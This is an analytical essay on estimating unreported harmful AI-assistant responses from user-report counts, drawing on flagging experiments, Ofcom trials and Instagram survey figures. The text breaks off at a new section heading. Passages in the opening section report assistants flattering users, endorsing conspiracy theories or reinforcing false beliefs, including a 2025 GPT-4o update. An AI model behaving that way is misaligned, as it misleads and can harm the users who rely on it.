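# How many harmful AI responses go unreported? What a fifty percent flagging rate for online abuse can and cannot tell us

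## Reporting rates and the step from reports to a total

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes give harmful responses. An assistant may encourage someone to stop taking their medication, for instance, or produce a slur, or back up a delusion. A response counts as harmful if it fails a stated standard, such as the policy of the company that runs the assistant (the provider) or the judgement of an expert reviewer, whether or not the user noticed or minded. Some users report these responses to the provider and others don't, so there are fewer reports than harmful responses. It is hard to know how many harmful responses go unreported, because the provider's count includes only the reported ones.

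One possible reporting rate comes from research on social media. In *Social bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025), participants flagged about half of the abusive comments in a mock feed. Flagging is the social media term for reporting, which means deliberately notifying the provider that an item is harmful. If users of AI assistants reported harmful responses at the same rate, 1,000 valid reports would imply 2,000 harmful responses, 1,000 of them unreported.

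The calculation is a single division:

total harmful items = valid reports ÷ capture rate

The capture rate is the share of all harmful items that at least one person reports. A valid report is one that a reviewer has confirmed, and each harmful item counts once however many people complained about it. With 1,000 valid reports in hand, everything depends on the divisor:

| Capture rate | Implied total | Unreported |
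|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 99,000 |

A one-point error in the capture rate changes the estimated total far more at the bottom of this table than at the top. If someone assumes a rate of 50% and the true rate is 49%, the estimate is about 40 items too low. If they assume 2% and the true rate is 1%, it is 50,000 items too low. Someone who knows only that the rate is "a few percent" therefore knows very little about the total.

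The same division makes trends hard to interpret, since reports can rise because there is more harm or because reporting is easier. *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes an experiment in which people browsed six clips on a mock video platform, three of them potentially harmful. Moving the reporting option from a menu to the main bar raised the share of participants who reported anything from 2% to 6%, although both groups had the same mix of clips. Someone who saw only the reports might have attributed the threefold increase to more harmful videos.

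### What counts as a report

To report a response in ChatGPT, a user taps the thumbs-down icon under it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. OpenAI also offers a web form. For Claude, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* directs people who think an output is inaccurate, biased or harmful to a thumbs-down button labelled "report issues" or to an email address. In Gemini, the user clicks "Bad response" and may then pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe". Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* directs legal complaints to a different menu.

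So in all three products, users start a harm report by clicking the same icon they would use to complain about a badly written poem. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a response mostly record whether the user was satisfied. When a user gives a thumbs-down without a reason, the provider has to guess why, and most of the possible reasons have nothing to do with harm.

There is also some evidence that people with a serious complaint avoid the thumbs buttons. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, gave 13 eBay users a prototype feedback tool and asked them to imagine that an AI feature had gone wrong. Those given an unhelpful answer went straight to the thumbs. Some of those given a potentially harmful one skipped the thumbs because they saw them as a vote, and searched the menus for a reporting option or wanted to tell the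 chatbot itself. Thirteen people testing one prototype cannot show how common this is, but another of the study's findings makes the confusion plausible. The researchers inspected 32 AI products that collect feedback. When a product offered preset reasons, these always included quality problems such as accuracy, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content.

Users may also like a harmful response. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classified more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It looked for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that an assistant distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Interactions with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. So did conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief. The thumbs-up rate was below the baseline when users had acted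 on the assistant's advice or judgements in ways they often came to regret. People have to recognise a harm before they can report it, and a false belief is hard to recognise for the person who holds it.

People seldom report even the content they openly dislike. In the Ofcom experiment, up to 27% of participants clicked "dislike" on the potentially harmful videos, but when the reporting option was behind a three-dot menu, 98% of participants reported nothing. Using thumbs-down counts in the formula instead of valid reports would add many complaints about quality and leave out harmful responses that users enjoyed.

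Reports can also be wrong. The false-report rate is the share of harmless items that get reported. The precision of reports is the share that reviewers find to concern a harmful item. Prevalence is the share of all items, reported or not, that are harmful. When harm is rare, even a low false-report rate can produce more mistaken reports than valid ones. Participants in the experiments by Enock and colleagues flagged between 1.3% and 3.6% of comments that were merely critical. At the lower rate, if 1,000 of a million responses were harmful, users would send in about 13,000 mistaken reports, and precision would be around 7% even if they also reported every harmful response. People using an assistant probably report harmless answers much less often than that, but the example shows why the formula starts from valid reports rather than a raw count.

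### Three meanings of "reporting rate"

People use the phrase "reporting rate" for at least three different quantities, and two of them happen to come out near one half.

The experiments measured the viewer reporting rate, which is the chance that one person who sees a harmful item reports it. Surveys often measure instead whether a person has ever reported anything. In a survey that Enock and colleagues cite, 86% of social media users knew they could report content, and 60% of those had done so at least once, so about 52% of all users had reported something. This is close to the experimental figure but doesn't confirm it, because people who rarely report can still have reported once. If people reported only 1% of the harmful posts they saw, each decision independent of the last, about half of them would have reported at least one after seeing 70. Asking people whether they reported the last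 harmful item they saw gives a measure closer to the viewer reporting rate, though it relies on memory and on people's own idea of what is harmful. Only two in ten users told Ofcom that they had reported the last piece of potentially harmful content they came across.

The third quantity, the capture rate, is the share of items that at least one person reports. It is the only one of the three that belongs in the formula. The other two describe people rather than items.

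The viewer reporting rate has two parts, which a model in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) separates. A user fails to examine an item, and so does not flag it, with probability γ. If the user does examine it and it is fake, they flag it with probability β. The viewer reporting rate is then (1 − γ) × β. Participants in the mock comment feed were told to read the comments and flag the offensive ones, which presumably pushed γ close to zero, so their flagging rate of one half mostly measures β. If only one viewer in ten examined a post in ordinary scrolling, and β stayed at one half, the viewer reporting rate would be 5%.

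### From one viewer to many

A post on a social platform may have thousands of viewers, and this changes the arithmetic completely. Say n people see a harmful post and each reports it with chance p, independently of the others. One viewer stays silent with chance 1 − p. All n stay silent with chance (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The post is captured in every other case, so

capture rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

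If each viewer has a probability p = 1% of reporting a harmful item, the chance that 100 viewers all stay silent is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the capture rate is about 63%. With one viewer, the capture rate is 1%. Given 1,000 valid reports, the implied total is roughly 1,600 harmful items with 100 viewers per item and 100,000 with one viewer per item, even though each viewer is equally likely to report in both cases.

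Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used this formula to predict how many of an interface's problems at least one of several testers would find, and it fitted data from 11 studies well. Their data also show that p can vary with the tester, so a value from one setting may not hold in another. On the same telephone banking system, a single non-specialist found 22% of the problems on average, a usability specialist 41%, and a person expert in both usability and that type of interface 60%.

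Nielsen and Landauer acknowledged that their formula assumes independence, and that the problems different people found were probably slightly correlated. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* argues that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about how people differ in the problems they discover, and that it can fail badly on a realistic test of a website.

Viewers' reports of harmful posts may not be independent, because some posts are much easier to object to than others. Suppose that one harmful post in ten is blatant and each viewer has a 10% chance of reporting it, while the other nine are subtle and nobody reports them. The average viewer reporting rate is still 1%. But 100 viewers will catch nearly all the blatant posts and none of the subtle ones, so about 10% of harmful posts will be reported, compared with the 63% the formula gives. Extra viewers also add little when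 a post circulates mainly among people who agree with it, since they are all inclined not to report it.

People can also become less likely to help as the number of witnesses grows, which psychologists call the bystander effect. The usual explanation is that each person feels less responsible. Kuś and Kocimska-Bortnowska (2023), in *Using Social Influence Technique as a Tool to Reduce the Diffusion*, tested this with 168 people on a simulated social network. Participants saw up to eight aggressive posts, each with a Report button and marked either "viewed 1 time" or "viewed 42 times". Those who believed many others had seen the posts reacted less often, according to a summary by SWPS University, where both researchers work. The evidence is a little mixed. Obermaier, Fawzi and Koch (2014), in *Bystanding or standing by?*, found no difference in students' willingness to step in between a bullying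 post with 24 viewers and one with 5,025, though that experiment kept only 66 participants. In their larger second experiment, which used more varied audience sizes, a bigger audience lowered people's sense of responsibility and with it their willingness to intervene.

Only a very large bystander effect would cancel the advantage of having more people who could report, though. If being in an audience of 100 halved each person's chance of reporting, from 1% to 0.5%, the capture rate would still be 39%. Each person's chance would have to fall about a hundredfold to bring the capture rate back down to 1%.

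A response in a private chat usually has one viewer. With n = 1, the formula reduces to p, so the capture rate equals the viewer reporting rate. Conversations that users choose to publish can have more viewers. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* explains that someone who opens a shared ChatGPT link can report it without signing in, and Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* describes a "report" button on shared Claude conversations.

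When only one person sees each response, independence between viewers is no longer a concern, but the method of averaging still matters. The capture rate is the average reporting rate over harmful responses, which may be far from the average over users. Suppose ten users each receive one harmful response and have a 50% chance of reporting it, while an eleventh receives 90 and reports none, perhaps because they welcome what the assistant tells them. The average user's reporting rate is then 45%, but the capture rate is only 5%.

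Many users can run into the same fault in an assistant in separate conversations, which gives the fault a large audience. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter users and endorse conspiracy theories. People complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use the case to argue for systematic collection of user reports. They point out that this fault was widespread and made for entertaining posts, unlike many serious faults. By the formula, if 500 people each meet a fault once and 1% of them report it, the chance that the provider hears about it is over 99%, even though about 495 of the 500 harmful responses go unreported. If only five people meet it, the chance that anyone reports it is about 5%.

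## The experiments behind the "about half" figure

Enock, Margetts and Bright (2026) describe the five experiments behind the "about half" figure in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*. They collected the data in 2023, and a first version of the paper appeared in 2025. *Royal Society Open Science* accepted the paper in June 2026. By then, they had changed "social bias" in the title to "ingroup bias", the tendency to favour one's own side.

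Only one of the ten overall flagging rates, two for each experiment, differs from the 2025 version. The rate for merely critical comments in Study 4a is now 3.0% instead of 3.6%. The new figure matches the average of the separate rates for criticism of a participant's own side (5%) and of the other side (0.98%).

### The mock comment feed

For each experiment, the researchers recruited 340 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The pay was about £9 an hour, and most people finished in about seven minutes. The researchers pre-registered all five experiments, meaning they recorded their planned analyses in advance.

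Half of each sample took one side of a dispute and half took the other. Study 1 had Democrats and Republicans, Study 2 had supporters and opponents of vaccination, and Study 3 had people who did and did not believe in human-made climate change. Studies 4a and 4b had supporters and opponents of abortion rights. The feed included two attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed either, leaving 310 to 320 people per experiment.

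Participants read a short news excerpt about the dispute and then scrolled through comments laid out like those under a news story. There were 24 abusive comments, 24 mildly critical ones and five neutral ones as filler. The researchers adapted the abuse from real examples, and it ranged from insults to calls for murder. One of the milder abusive comments, aimed at a party's supporters, was "you are a disgrace to the human race". A typical critical comment was that the party's supporters "focus on the wrong issues". The wording was the same whichever side a comment targeted, so the researchers could compare how often people flagged the same insult against allies and opponents. Each participant saw comments about only one side in Studies 1 to 4a, while the feed in Study 4b included attacks on both.

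Every comment had a flag icon under it. One click highlighted the icon and a second click removed the highlight. Participants did not have to open a menu, choose a reason or submit a form.

Before participants started, the researchers reminded them that many platforms let people report hateful or violent posts, and warned them that some of the comments might be abusive. The researchers then asked them to flag any comments they found offensive and "would typically wish to flag" in daily life, and repeated this instruction just before showing the comments.

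### What participants flagged

| Study | Topic | People analysed | Abuse flagged | Criticism flagged | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party politics | 316 | 47.1% | 1.3% | 50.5% | 43.8% |
| 2 | Vaccination | 316 | 52.4% | 1.6% | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| 3 | Climate change | 320 | 52.5% | 2.5% | 56.5% | 48.6% |
| 4a | Abortion, one side attacked | 319 | 59.6% | 3.0% | 65.4% | 53.7% |
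| 4b | Abortion, both sides attacked | 310 | 58.5% | 3.5% | 60.4% | 56.6% |

The flagging rate for abuse averaged 54% across the five experiments, so "about half" is a fair summary. The spread between experiments makes little difference to the kind of estimate in section 1. For example, 1,000 valid reports would imply about 2,120 harmful items at the lowest rate in the table and about 1,680 at the highest.

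Participants were good at telling abuse from criticism. Of the flags they placed on these two kinds of comment, 94% to 97% were on abuse. Precision this high depends on the feed containing as much abuse as criticism.

Participants flagged most often in the two abortion experiments, where the researchers had rewritten some comments to resemble misogynistic abuse, including threats of sexual assault. Enock and colleagues suggest that people flag more when the language is especially emotive. But these experiments also had a different topic and different participants, so the wording may not be the only reason.

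An average of one half could come from very different patterns of flagging. Perhaps everyone flagged the worst half of the abuse and let the milder insults go. The unreported items would then be milder than the reported ones, and someone who doubled the number of reports to estimate the total would overstate the amount of severe abuse. Or perhaps half the participants flagged nearly all of the abuse and the rest flagged almost none, in which case the unreported items would be about as bad as the reported ones.

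### Ingroup bias

In all five experiments, participants flagged abuse of their own side more often than abuse of the other side. The gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points in Study 4b to 11.7 points in Study 4a.

Enock and colleagues write that participants were "between 17% and 63% more likely" to flag abuse of their own side. Those percentages match the paper's odds ratios of 1.17 and 1.63, where odds are the chance of flagging divided by the chance of not flagging. In Study 4a, the flagging rate was 65.4% for abuse of one's own side and 53.7% for abuse of the other. The odds of flagging were therefore 1.63 times as high for one's own side (65.4/34.6 compared with 53.7/46.3), but the likelihood was only about 1.22 times as high. Measured by likelihood, the range is 7% to 22%.

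The bias varied between groups. In Study 1, Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats. Democrats flagged about 46% of each. In Study 4b, supporters of abortion rights favoured their own side when flagging abuse, while opponents did so only when flagging criticism. The researchers found no consistent left–right pattern, and they hadn't measured political orientation or how strongly people identified with their side.

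Some of these subgroup results also depend on the statistical method. The data did not fully meet the assumptions of the main analysis, which compared average flagging rates, so the researchers added a second one that treated each comment as a separate yes-or-no decision. Both analyses showed an overall bias in every experiment. In Study 2, though, only the second showed that the bias took different forms in supporters and opponents of vaccination.

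The bias was proportionally much larger for criticism. In Study 3, participants flagged 4.6% of the critical comments about their own side and 0.5% of those about the other side, a ninefold difference. Mistaken reports would therefore come disproportionately from people who dislike seeing their own side criticised.

When both sides came under attack in the same feed, the gap in flagging abuse shrank from 11.7 points to 3.8. The researchers think that seeing abuse of both groups may have reminded participants that the experience was shared. People may also want to look consistent, and a double standard is easier to notice when both kinds of comment are on the same page.

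Because of this bias, the reporting rate used to estimate a total depends partly on who is reading. Suppose two groups receive equal amounts of abuse, but one has far more members in the audience. Abuse aimed at that group will attract more reports, so a count of reports will make the group seem more heavily abused. The effect is modest, though, and even in Study 4a, using one side's rate in place of the other's would change an estimated total by only about a fifth.

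### What a flagging rate of one half measures

The design removed most of the ordinary reasons for not reporting. Participants had to read the comments as their task, so few would have missed the abuse. The researchers had shown them the button, which took one click, and they saw the instruction to use it shortly before they began. They mainly had to judge whether each comment was bad enough to flag.

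The instruction may partly explain why participants left nearly half of the abuse unflagged. It asked them to flag a comment only if it was offensive and they would typically wish to flag it in daily life. Someone who found a comment vile but never reports anything online could therefore follow the instruction and flag nothing. Participants may also have grown tired of clicking, or decided that an insult to a political party was unpleasant but allowed.

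The rate depends on what people think they would wish to do, so it doesn't purely measure whether they recognise abuse. It also doesn't measure everyday behaviour, because people may wish to report more abuse than they actually do.

Enock and colleagues paid their participants and did not design the samples to represent the US population, so they caution that the results "cannot be taken as estimates of population-level flagging rates". They also note that the mock feed lacked usernames, profile pictures and likes, that real users are often distracted and scroll faster, and that the experiments covered only text and only participants in the United States. People who see a lot of abuse may also become used to it and report less, they suggest, although the studies they cite found evidence both for and against this.

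Participants had clear instructions and reminders, and they flagged far more than surveys suggest people do in daily life. The researchers therefore propose that guidance and encouragement could raise reporting on real platforms. They call this an "initial indication", which seems right, because every participant in all five experiments received the instructions and there was no comparison group without them.

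An experiment in the European Union produced a similar rate with a different task. In *Moral judgment of objectionable online content*, Vahed, Goanta and colleagues showed 294 social media users 66 images, a third of which depicted something morally negative. Participants had to choose "like", "dislike" or "report" for each image, and were told to use "report" for content that should be removed from the internet. Participants reported 43% of the negative images and disliked 49%, but reported only about 0.25% of the neutral ones. Here too, reporting took one click and everyone saw the option. Participants also had to respond to every image, so they could not scroll past.

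Vahed and colleagues told half of the participants that they were "user content moderators" responsible for identifying inappropriate content, and told the rest to respond as they normally would. The moderators' reporting rate across all images was about two percentage points higher. This is a small effect, but both groups had to decide whether to report each image, so the experiment tested only the added sense of responsibility. It did not test whether people report more when asked to consider it than when left to think of it themselves.

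### Ofcom's trials, where nobody asked for reports

Ofcom commissioned two randomised trials that come closer to testing that difference. The research agency Kantar Public ran both on a mock video platform. In the main part of each trial, nobody told participants to report anything.

The button trial, described in section 1, moved the reporting option from a menu to the main bar. Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Ofcom online trials*, studied 2,400 UK adults who had used a video-sharing platform in the past year. Participants were shown six videos and could skip any of them. The neutral ones included a pancake recipe and a rocket landing. The potentially harmful ones showed misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines, a racist confrontation on the London Underground and homophobic remarks. All the videos were legal, and the agency left out subjects such as suicide and self-harm to avoid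 distressing participants.

The agency randomly assigned people to four versions of the platform. The first had the menu and the second had a visible flag. The third had the flag and a prompt asking people who disliked or commented on a video whether they wanted to report it too. The fourth added a shorter, simpler list of reasons for reporting.

Before the videos, the agency showed participants a labelled picture of their version of the platform and let them try its buttons, including the reporting option, on a harmless clip. Even so, few people reported anything with the menu or with the flag alone. Adding the prompt raised the share who reported at least one potentially harmful video from 6% to 22%. The simpler list of reasons did not raise it further (21%).

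*Available but Not Usable* (2026) evaluated four social media platforms and found that Instagram and YouTube still put the reporting option behind a three-dot menu. After opening the menu, users on all four platforms had to select the reporting option, choose a reason and confirm.

The tutorial trial kept the visible flag for everyone and varied what people learned beforehand. In March 2023, Ratajczak, Riddle and colleagues tested 2,862 UK adults using the same three potentially harmful videos (*Boosts for online safety*). One group received no introduction to the platform. The others had a tutorial, which was either a few annotated screens, a video or an interactive exercise in which they had to try each button. Ofcom's *Boosting users' safety online* (2023) gives "reporting" rates of 4% without a tutorial and 9%, 16% and 23% with the three tutorials.

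### People or videos

According to the technical reports, these percentages are the share of people in each trial who reported at least one of the three potentially harmful videos. They are easy to misread because a caption in Ofcom's summary of the button trial describes that trial's figures as the percentage of videos reported, while the text on the same page refers to participants.

The 22% is not directly comparable with the rate of about one half from the mock comment feed, which is a share of comments. Someone who reported one video out of three counts fully towards the 22%, although they let the other two pass. The comparable figure is the viewer reporting rate, the share of potentially harmful videos that participants reported.

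Ratajczak and colleagues give this rate for the 2,330 people in the tutorial trial who watched at least a moment of every video. For the button trial, readers can estimate it from the percentages of people who reported one, two or three videos. For example, with the prompt, 11% reported one video, 7% reported two and 4% reported three. For every 100 people, that is 11 + 14 + 12 = 37 reports out of a possible 300, or about 12%.

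| Version of the mock platform | People who reported at least one video | Viewer reporting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Button trial: option in a menu | 2% | 1–2% |
| Button trial: visible flag | 6% | 3–4% |
| Button trial: flag and prompt | 22% | 12–13% |
| Button trial: flag, prompt and simpler reasons | 21% | 12–13% |
| Tutorial trial: no tutorial | 4% | 2% |
| Tutorial trial: annotated screens | 9% | 5% |
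| Tutorial trial: video | 16% | 9% |
| Tutorial trial: interactive exercise | 23% | 13% |

The gap between the two lines of research is therefore wider than it appears from Ofcom's headline figures. Participants flagged 54% of the abusive comments on average, but reported at most 13% of the potentially harmful videos.

### Why the prompt and the tutorials worked

The main obstacle in the button trial seems to have been starting a report rather than finishing one. In the first three versions of the platform, everyone who began a report on a potentially harmful video finished it. This helps explain why offering simpler reasons for reporting did not increase the number of reports.

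Ofcom's *Behavioural insights for online safety* (2022) suggests that some participants had been disliking videos instead of reporting them. Between 23% and 27% of people disliked each of the potentially harmful videos. The prompt appeared just after they disliked a video and invited them to consider reporting it, which they may not have had in mind.

If about a quarter of viewers disliked each video in every version of the platform, and nearly all the reports came from them, then a viewer reporting rate of 1–2% with the option in a menu would mean that between one in 25 and one in 12 of those who disliked a video reported it. With the prompt, about one in two of them would have reported it. This estimate is crude because people could report a video without disliking it, and some saw the prompt because they had commented.

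The tutorials covered liking, disliking, sharing, skipping and commenting as well as reporting, and people also used other buttons more afterwards. The share of potentially harmful videos that participants disliked rose from 15% without a tutorial to between 24% and 34% with one. The interactive exercise led to the most reports but the video tutorial led to the most dislikes, so practising how to complete a report may have had a separate effect.

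Neither approach led to many mistaken reports. In the tutorial trial, no group made more than 10 reports of neutral videos. In the button trial, the largest number was 12, in the version with simpler reasons. But few people would object to a neutral video such as a pancake recipe, so this was an easier test than the critical comments in the mock feed.

Both trials may overstate what the same changes would do on a real platform. Ofcom notes that participants knew they were in an experiment and may have reported because it seemed the right thing to do. That concern is probably greatest for the prompt and the interactive tutorial, which drew attention to reporting most directly. People might also start to ignore a prompt after seeing it many times, and the trials lasted only six videos.

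Other social cues can raise reporting. *Mobilizing the bystanders* cites earlier research in which people flagged more cyberbullying when moderators were visible and when reporting seemed to be the norm.

### What people do when someone asks

The researchers asked participants to make a report only at the end of the tutorial trial. They showed everyone another video, of children fighting, and told them to imagine that they had decided to report it. In the group without a tutorial, 41% completed a report, compared with 48%, 51% and 60% in the three tutorial groups.

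These rates are very similar to those from the mock comment feed, but they measure only whether participants could and would report when asked, not whether they would decide to report on their own. Among people in the no-tutorial group who skipped the video instead of reporting it, 41% said they didn't know how to report, 20% didn't want to, 12% thought it took too much time, and the rest chose "other". Among people who skipped the video after doing the interactive exercise, only 20% said they didn't know how.

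The rate was around one half in both settings, but for different reasons. In the mock comment feed, everyone had just seen how to use the flag, so the rate depended on whether they thought a comment deserved it. In the follow-up to the tutorial trial, the researchers told people to suppose that the video deserved a report, and many still did not complete one. The similar numbers give no reason to think that people naturally tend to report half of what they see.

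The button trial also shows how far what people say they would report can differ from what they do report. After the videos, the researchers asked participants whether they would report potentially harmful videos in the future. The median answer was 6 ("agree") on a seven-point agreement scale. Yet most people in every version of the platform had just seen three such videos and reported none, though some may not have considered those videos harmful. This difference is a reason to be cautious about any instruction that relies on what people would "wish to flag", as the one for the mock comment feed did.

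### Instruction, interface and content

Ofcom's trials provide good evidence that the interface affects how often people report harmful content. The agency randomly assigned people to versions of the platform and showed them the same videos, so apart from chance differences, the flag and the prompt must have caused the rise from 2% to 22%. Applying the viewer reporting rates to 1,000 valid reports from single viewers would give an estimate of between 50,000 and 100,000 harmful items with the menu, and about 8,000 with the prompt.

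The evidence about the instruction is weaker. People in the no-tutorial group reported about 2% of the potentially harmful videos on their own initiative, and 41% of the group completed a report when asked. The comparison is useful because it involves the same people on the same platform. But the request came last, concerned a different video and told them to imagine that the decision was already made. The result suggests that inability to use the button doesn't explain most of the earlier failure to report, at least among the 41%. We still can't tell how many people would have reported if the researchers had asked them, as in the mock comment feed, to report whatever they found offensive.

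The two lines of research also used very different content, which can change the flagging rate. In Study 1 of the mock comment feed, the same participants, given one button and one instruction, flagged 47.1% of the abuse and 1.3% of the criticism. If Ofcom's participants saw the three videos as closer to harsh opinion than to abuse, they might have reported few of them even with a one-click flag and clear instructions. The dislike rate of about a quarter suggests that many viewers did not object strongly, although people can object without pressing any button.

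The amount of harmful content is a less likely explanation. Half of Ofcom's videos were potentially harmful, and 24 of the 53 comments in the mock feed were abusive, so a large share of harmful items was not enough by itself to produce a high reporting rate.

The mock feed also used text and American participants, while Ofcom used video and British participants. Flagging took one click in the feed, but reporting on the video platform also required giving a reason and clicking submit. The gap between 54% and 1–2% combines the effects of all these differences with those of the instruction and the content, and the published averages are not enough to separate them. Researchers could isolate the effect of the instruction by showing the same 24 abusive comments, with the same flag, to two groups and asking only one group to look for comments to report.

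## Everyday reporting on social platforms and in games

Most of the evidence on how often people report harmful content in daily life comes from surveys. Some ask people whether they have ever reported anything, and others ask about the last harmful item they saw. A few companies have released figures from their own records.

### People who have ever reported something

Several survey figures come close to one half, but they count people who have ever reported something rather than reported posts. One is the 52% of UK social media users in section 1. Another comes from a 2018 survey by Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, in which 21% of UK adult internet users had reported harmful content and 45% had experienced some form of online harm. If everyone who reported was among that 45%, about 47% of those who had experienced harm had reported something.

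German figures are similar. In *Bystanders and Reporters*, Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026) cite surveys in which 34% of the general population and just over half of politically active people had reported content to a platform. Only around 5% had reported through an outside organisation.

Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025) surveyed 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17. Of the 71% who had experienced harm online, 36% had reported it to the platform.

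All these figures depend on how much harmful content people have encountered, as well as how willing they are to report it. For example, 54% of the vulnerable children in the Internet Matters survey had reported harm, compared with 33% of the others. The vulnerable group included children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help. These children may be more willing to report harm, or they may have encountered it more often and so had more chances to report it.

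Some people also report far more often than others. Quint and colleagues surveyed 699 people who had used REspect!, a German service that takes reports of possibly illegal content. Many had also reported content to platforms or other websites ten or more times, while a sizeable minority had done so only once. The respondents were more educated, more politically active and further to the left than the general population. They chose to take part, so the survey probably over-represents the people keenest to report. Still, if a small and unusual group sends many of the reports, the reports a platform receives will mostly cover the harmful content that this group comes across.

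### The last harmful item people saw

Ofcom's 2023 figure of two in ten comes from asking people about the most recent harmful item they encountered, which removes the effect of a long history online. In Ofcom's *Online Nations Report 2025* (2025), 35% of adults in June 2025 said they had reported or flagged the latest potential harm they encountered.

Much of this apparent rise may come from what Ofcom counted as a report. The 2024 survey, *Questionnaire Wave 6*, offered several answers that could count as reporting, including "Clicked the report/flag button, or marked as junk", complaining to the website, and flagging "content I am not interested in seeing". Ofcom then asked what had happened to the report, but only of people who had used the button or had gone to the police, a support service or another outside body.

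In 2025, that narrower group had an estimated 1,020 members, because the 338 people who knew the outcome of their report made up 33% of it. That is 23% of the 4,482 people who answered the question about their latest encounter, so the share who pressed a report button may have been close to two in ten in 2025 as well. Even this share includes people who marked an email as junk, and 8% of the latest encounters happened by email.

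Ofcom also defined harm broadly in the survey, showing people a list of 41 potential harms that ranged from child sexual abuse content to swearing. Only a quarter of people were "really bothered or extremely offended" by their latest encounter. An expert reviewer might judge many of these items harmless, so we can't tell from the survey how often people report the serious ones.

Children report less often. In Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), 12% of 11- to 17-year-olds who had seen harmful content said in November and December 2025 that they had reported it to the service, although 87% knew about the reporting tool. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (2025) found a reporting rate of 11% earlier that year, before new child-safety rules came into force in July. In older Ofcom research on people aged 13 to 24, about one in six of those who had seen potentially harmful content reported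 it, according to Research Live's *One in six young people flag harmful content online*.

Ofcom also writes that 19% of 8- to 17-year-olds "who wanted to report something did so" on at least one service in the previous four weeks. The wording is ambiguous. It may mean that 19% of all the children both wanted to report something and did, or that only 19% of those who wanted to report something did. The second reading would be more evidence that wanting to report something is a poor guide to actually reporting it.

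### Errors in what people remember

Memory probably pushes the survey figures up, because people forget most of what they scroll past but are more likely to remember a post they reported.

Suppose everyone sees ten harmful posts in four weeks and has a 2% chance of reporting each one. About 18% of people will report at least one post. If all of them later remember the post they reported as the most recent harmful post they saw, the survey will show a reporting rate of 18%, nine times the true viewer reporting rate. This is an extreme case, but it shows how a survey figure of two in ten could be consistent with the 1–2% rate in Ofcom's trial when the reporting option was behind a menu.

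People may also say they reported something when they didn't, because reporting sounds responsible. This is easier to do in a survey than in Ofcom's trials, where participants had to press a button to report.

Surveys like these also average over people instead of items, which can give a very different rate. Ofcom asks how many times people encountered the harm in the past four weeks, and it publishes the underlying data on its page *Experiences of using online services* (2024). A researcher could give more weight to people who encountered the harm more often, which would bring the figure closer to a rate per item.

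### Instagram's one percent

A much lower figure comes from inside Instagram. Arturo Bejar led engineering for user safety at Facebook until 2015 and consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Bejar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of Instagram users had a negative experience each week. Only 1% of those people reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a negative experience, 51 would report it and one would get the content removed.

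Bejar first gave these numbers in a 2021 email to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* includes the email and Bejar's notes on the company's surveys. One survey, TRIPS, regularly asked users whether they had encountered problems such as bullying, hate speech or false content. It included the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" so that people would not report older experiences as recent. A more detailed survey, BEEF, first asked users whether they had had any bad experience in the past seven days. Only those who said yes went on to questions about particular kinds of experience.

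This two-part design led to a mix-up of denominators. Bejar's email to Zuckerberg said that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week, but that was the share among those who had reported some bad experience in the survey. Among all users that age, the figure was 13%. According to Bejar's notes, the mistake affected only the breakdown by age, so it does not cast doubt on the 51%.

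The 1% is harder to interpret because the email doesn't explain how it was measured. Researchers could have asked people whether they had reported the content, or compared the survey with the company's records of reports. Either way, the 1% is a share of people, so the rate per item could be lower still.

Bad experiences also include much that doesn't violate Instagram's rules. Bejar's daughter posted a video about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen". It upset her, but Bejar described it as far from breaking the rules. In the email, he also raised the possibility that enforcing the rules could address only "a single digit percentage" of what was harming people.

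The reporting rate for rule-breaking content could therefore be very different from 1%. Suppose 10,000 people each had one bad experience, and 5% of these experiences, or 500, involved rule-breaking content. At Bejar's rates, 100 people would report and two would get the content removed. If only those two reports were valid, people reported 0.4% of the rule-breaking content. If all 100 were valid and moderators wrongly rejected 98 of them, people reported 20%.

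According to Bejar, Meta responds to figures like these by pointing to its investment in moderation and to prevalence, which it defines narrowly, by its own rules. Prevalence can be low even when many people have bad experiences each week, and even if everyone agrees on what counts as harmful. If one post in 2,000 is harmful and a person sees 2,000 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one harmful post is about 63%.

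Bejar's testimony also suggests that reporting on a real platform can depend heavily on the form people fill in. During his first period at Facebook, the team built a tool for teenagers having trouble with other users. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed it. The team then developed the wording with teenagers and covered more kinds of problem, and completion rose to 82% despite the extra steps. In Ofcom's button trial, by contrast, almost everyone who began a report finished it, perhaps because it was a simple form on a mock platform.

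### Voice chat in Call of Duty

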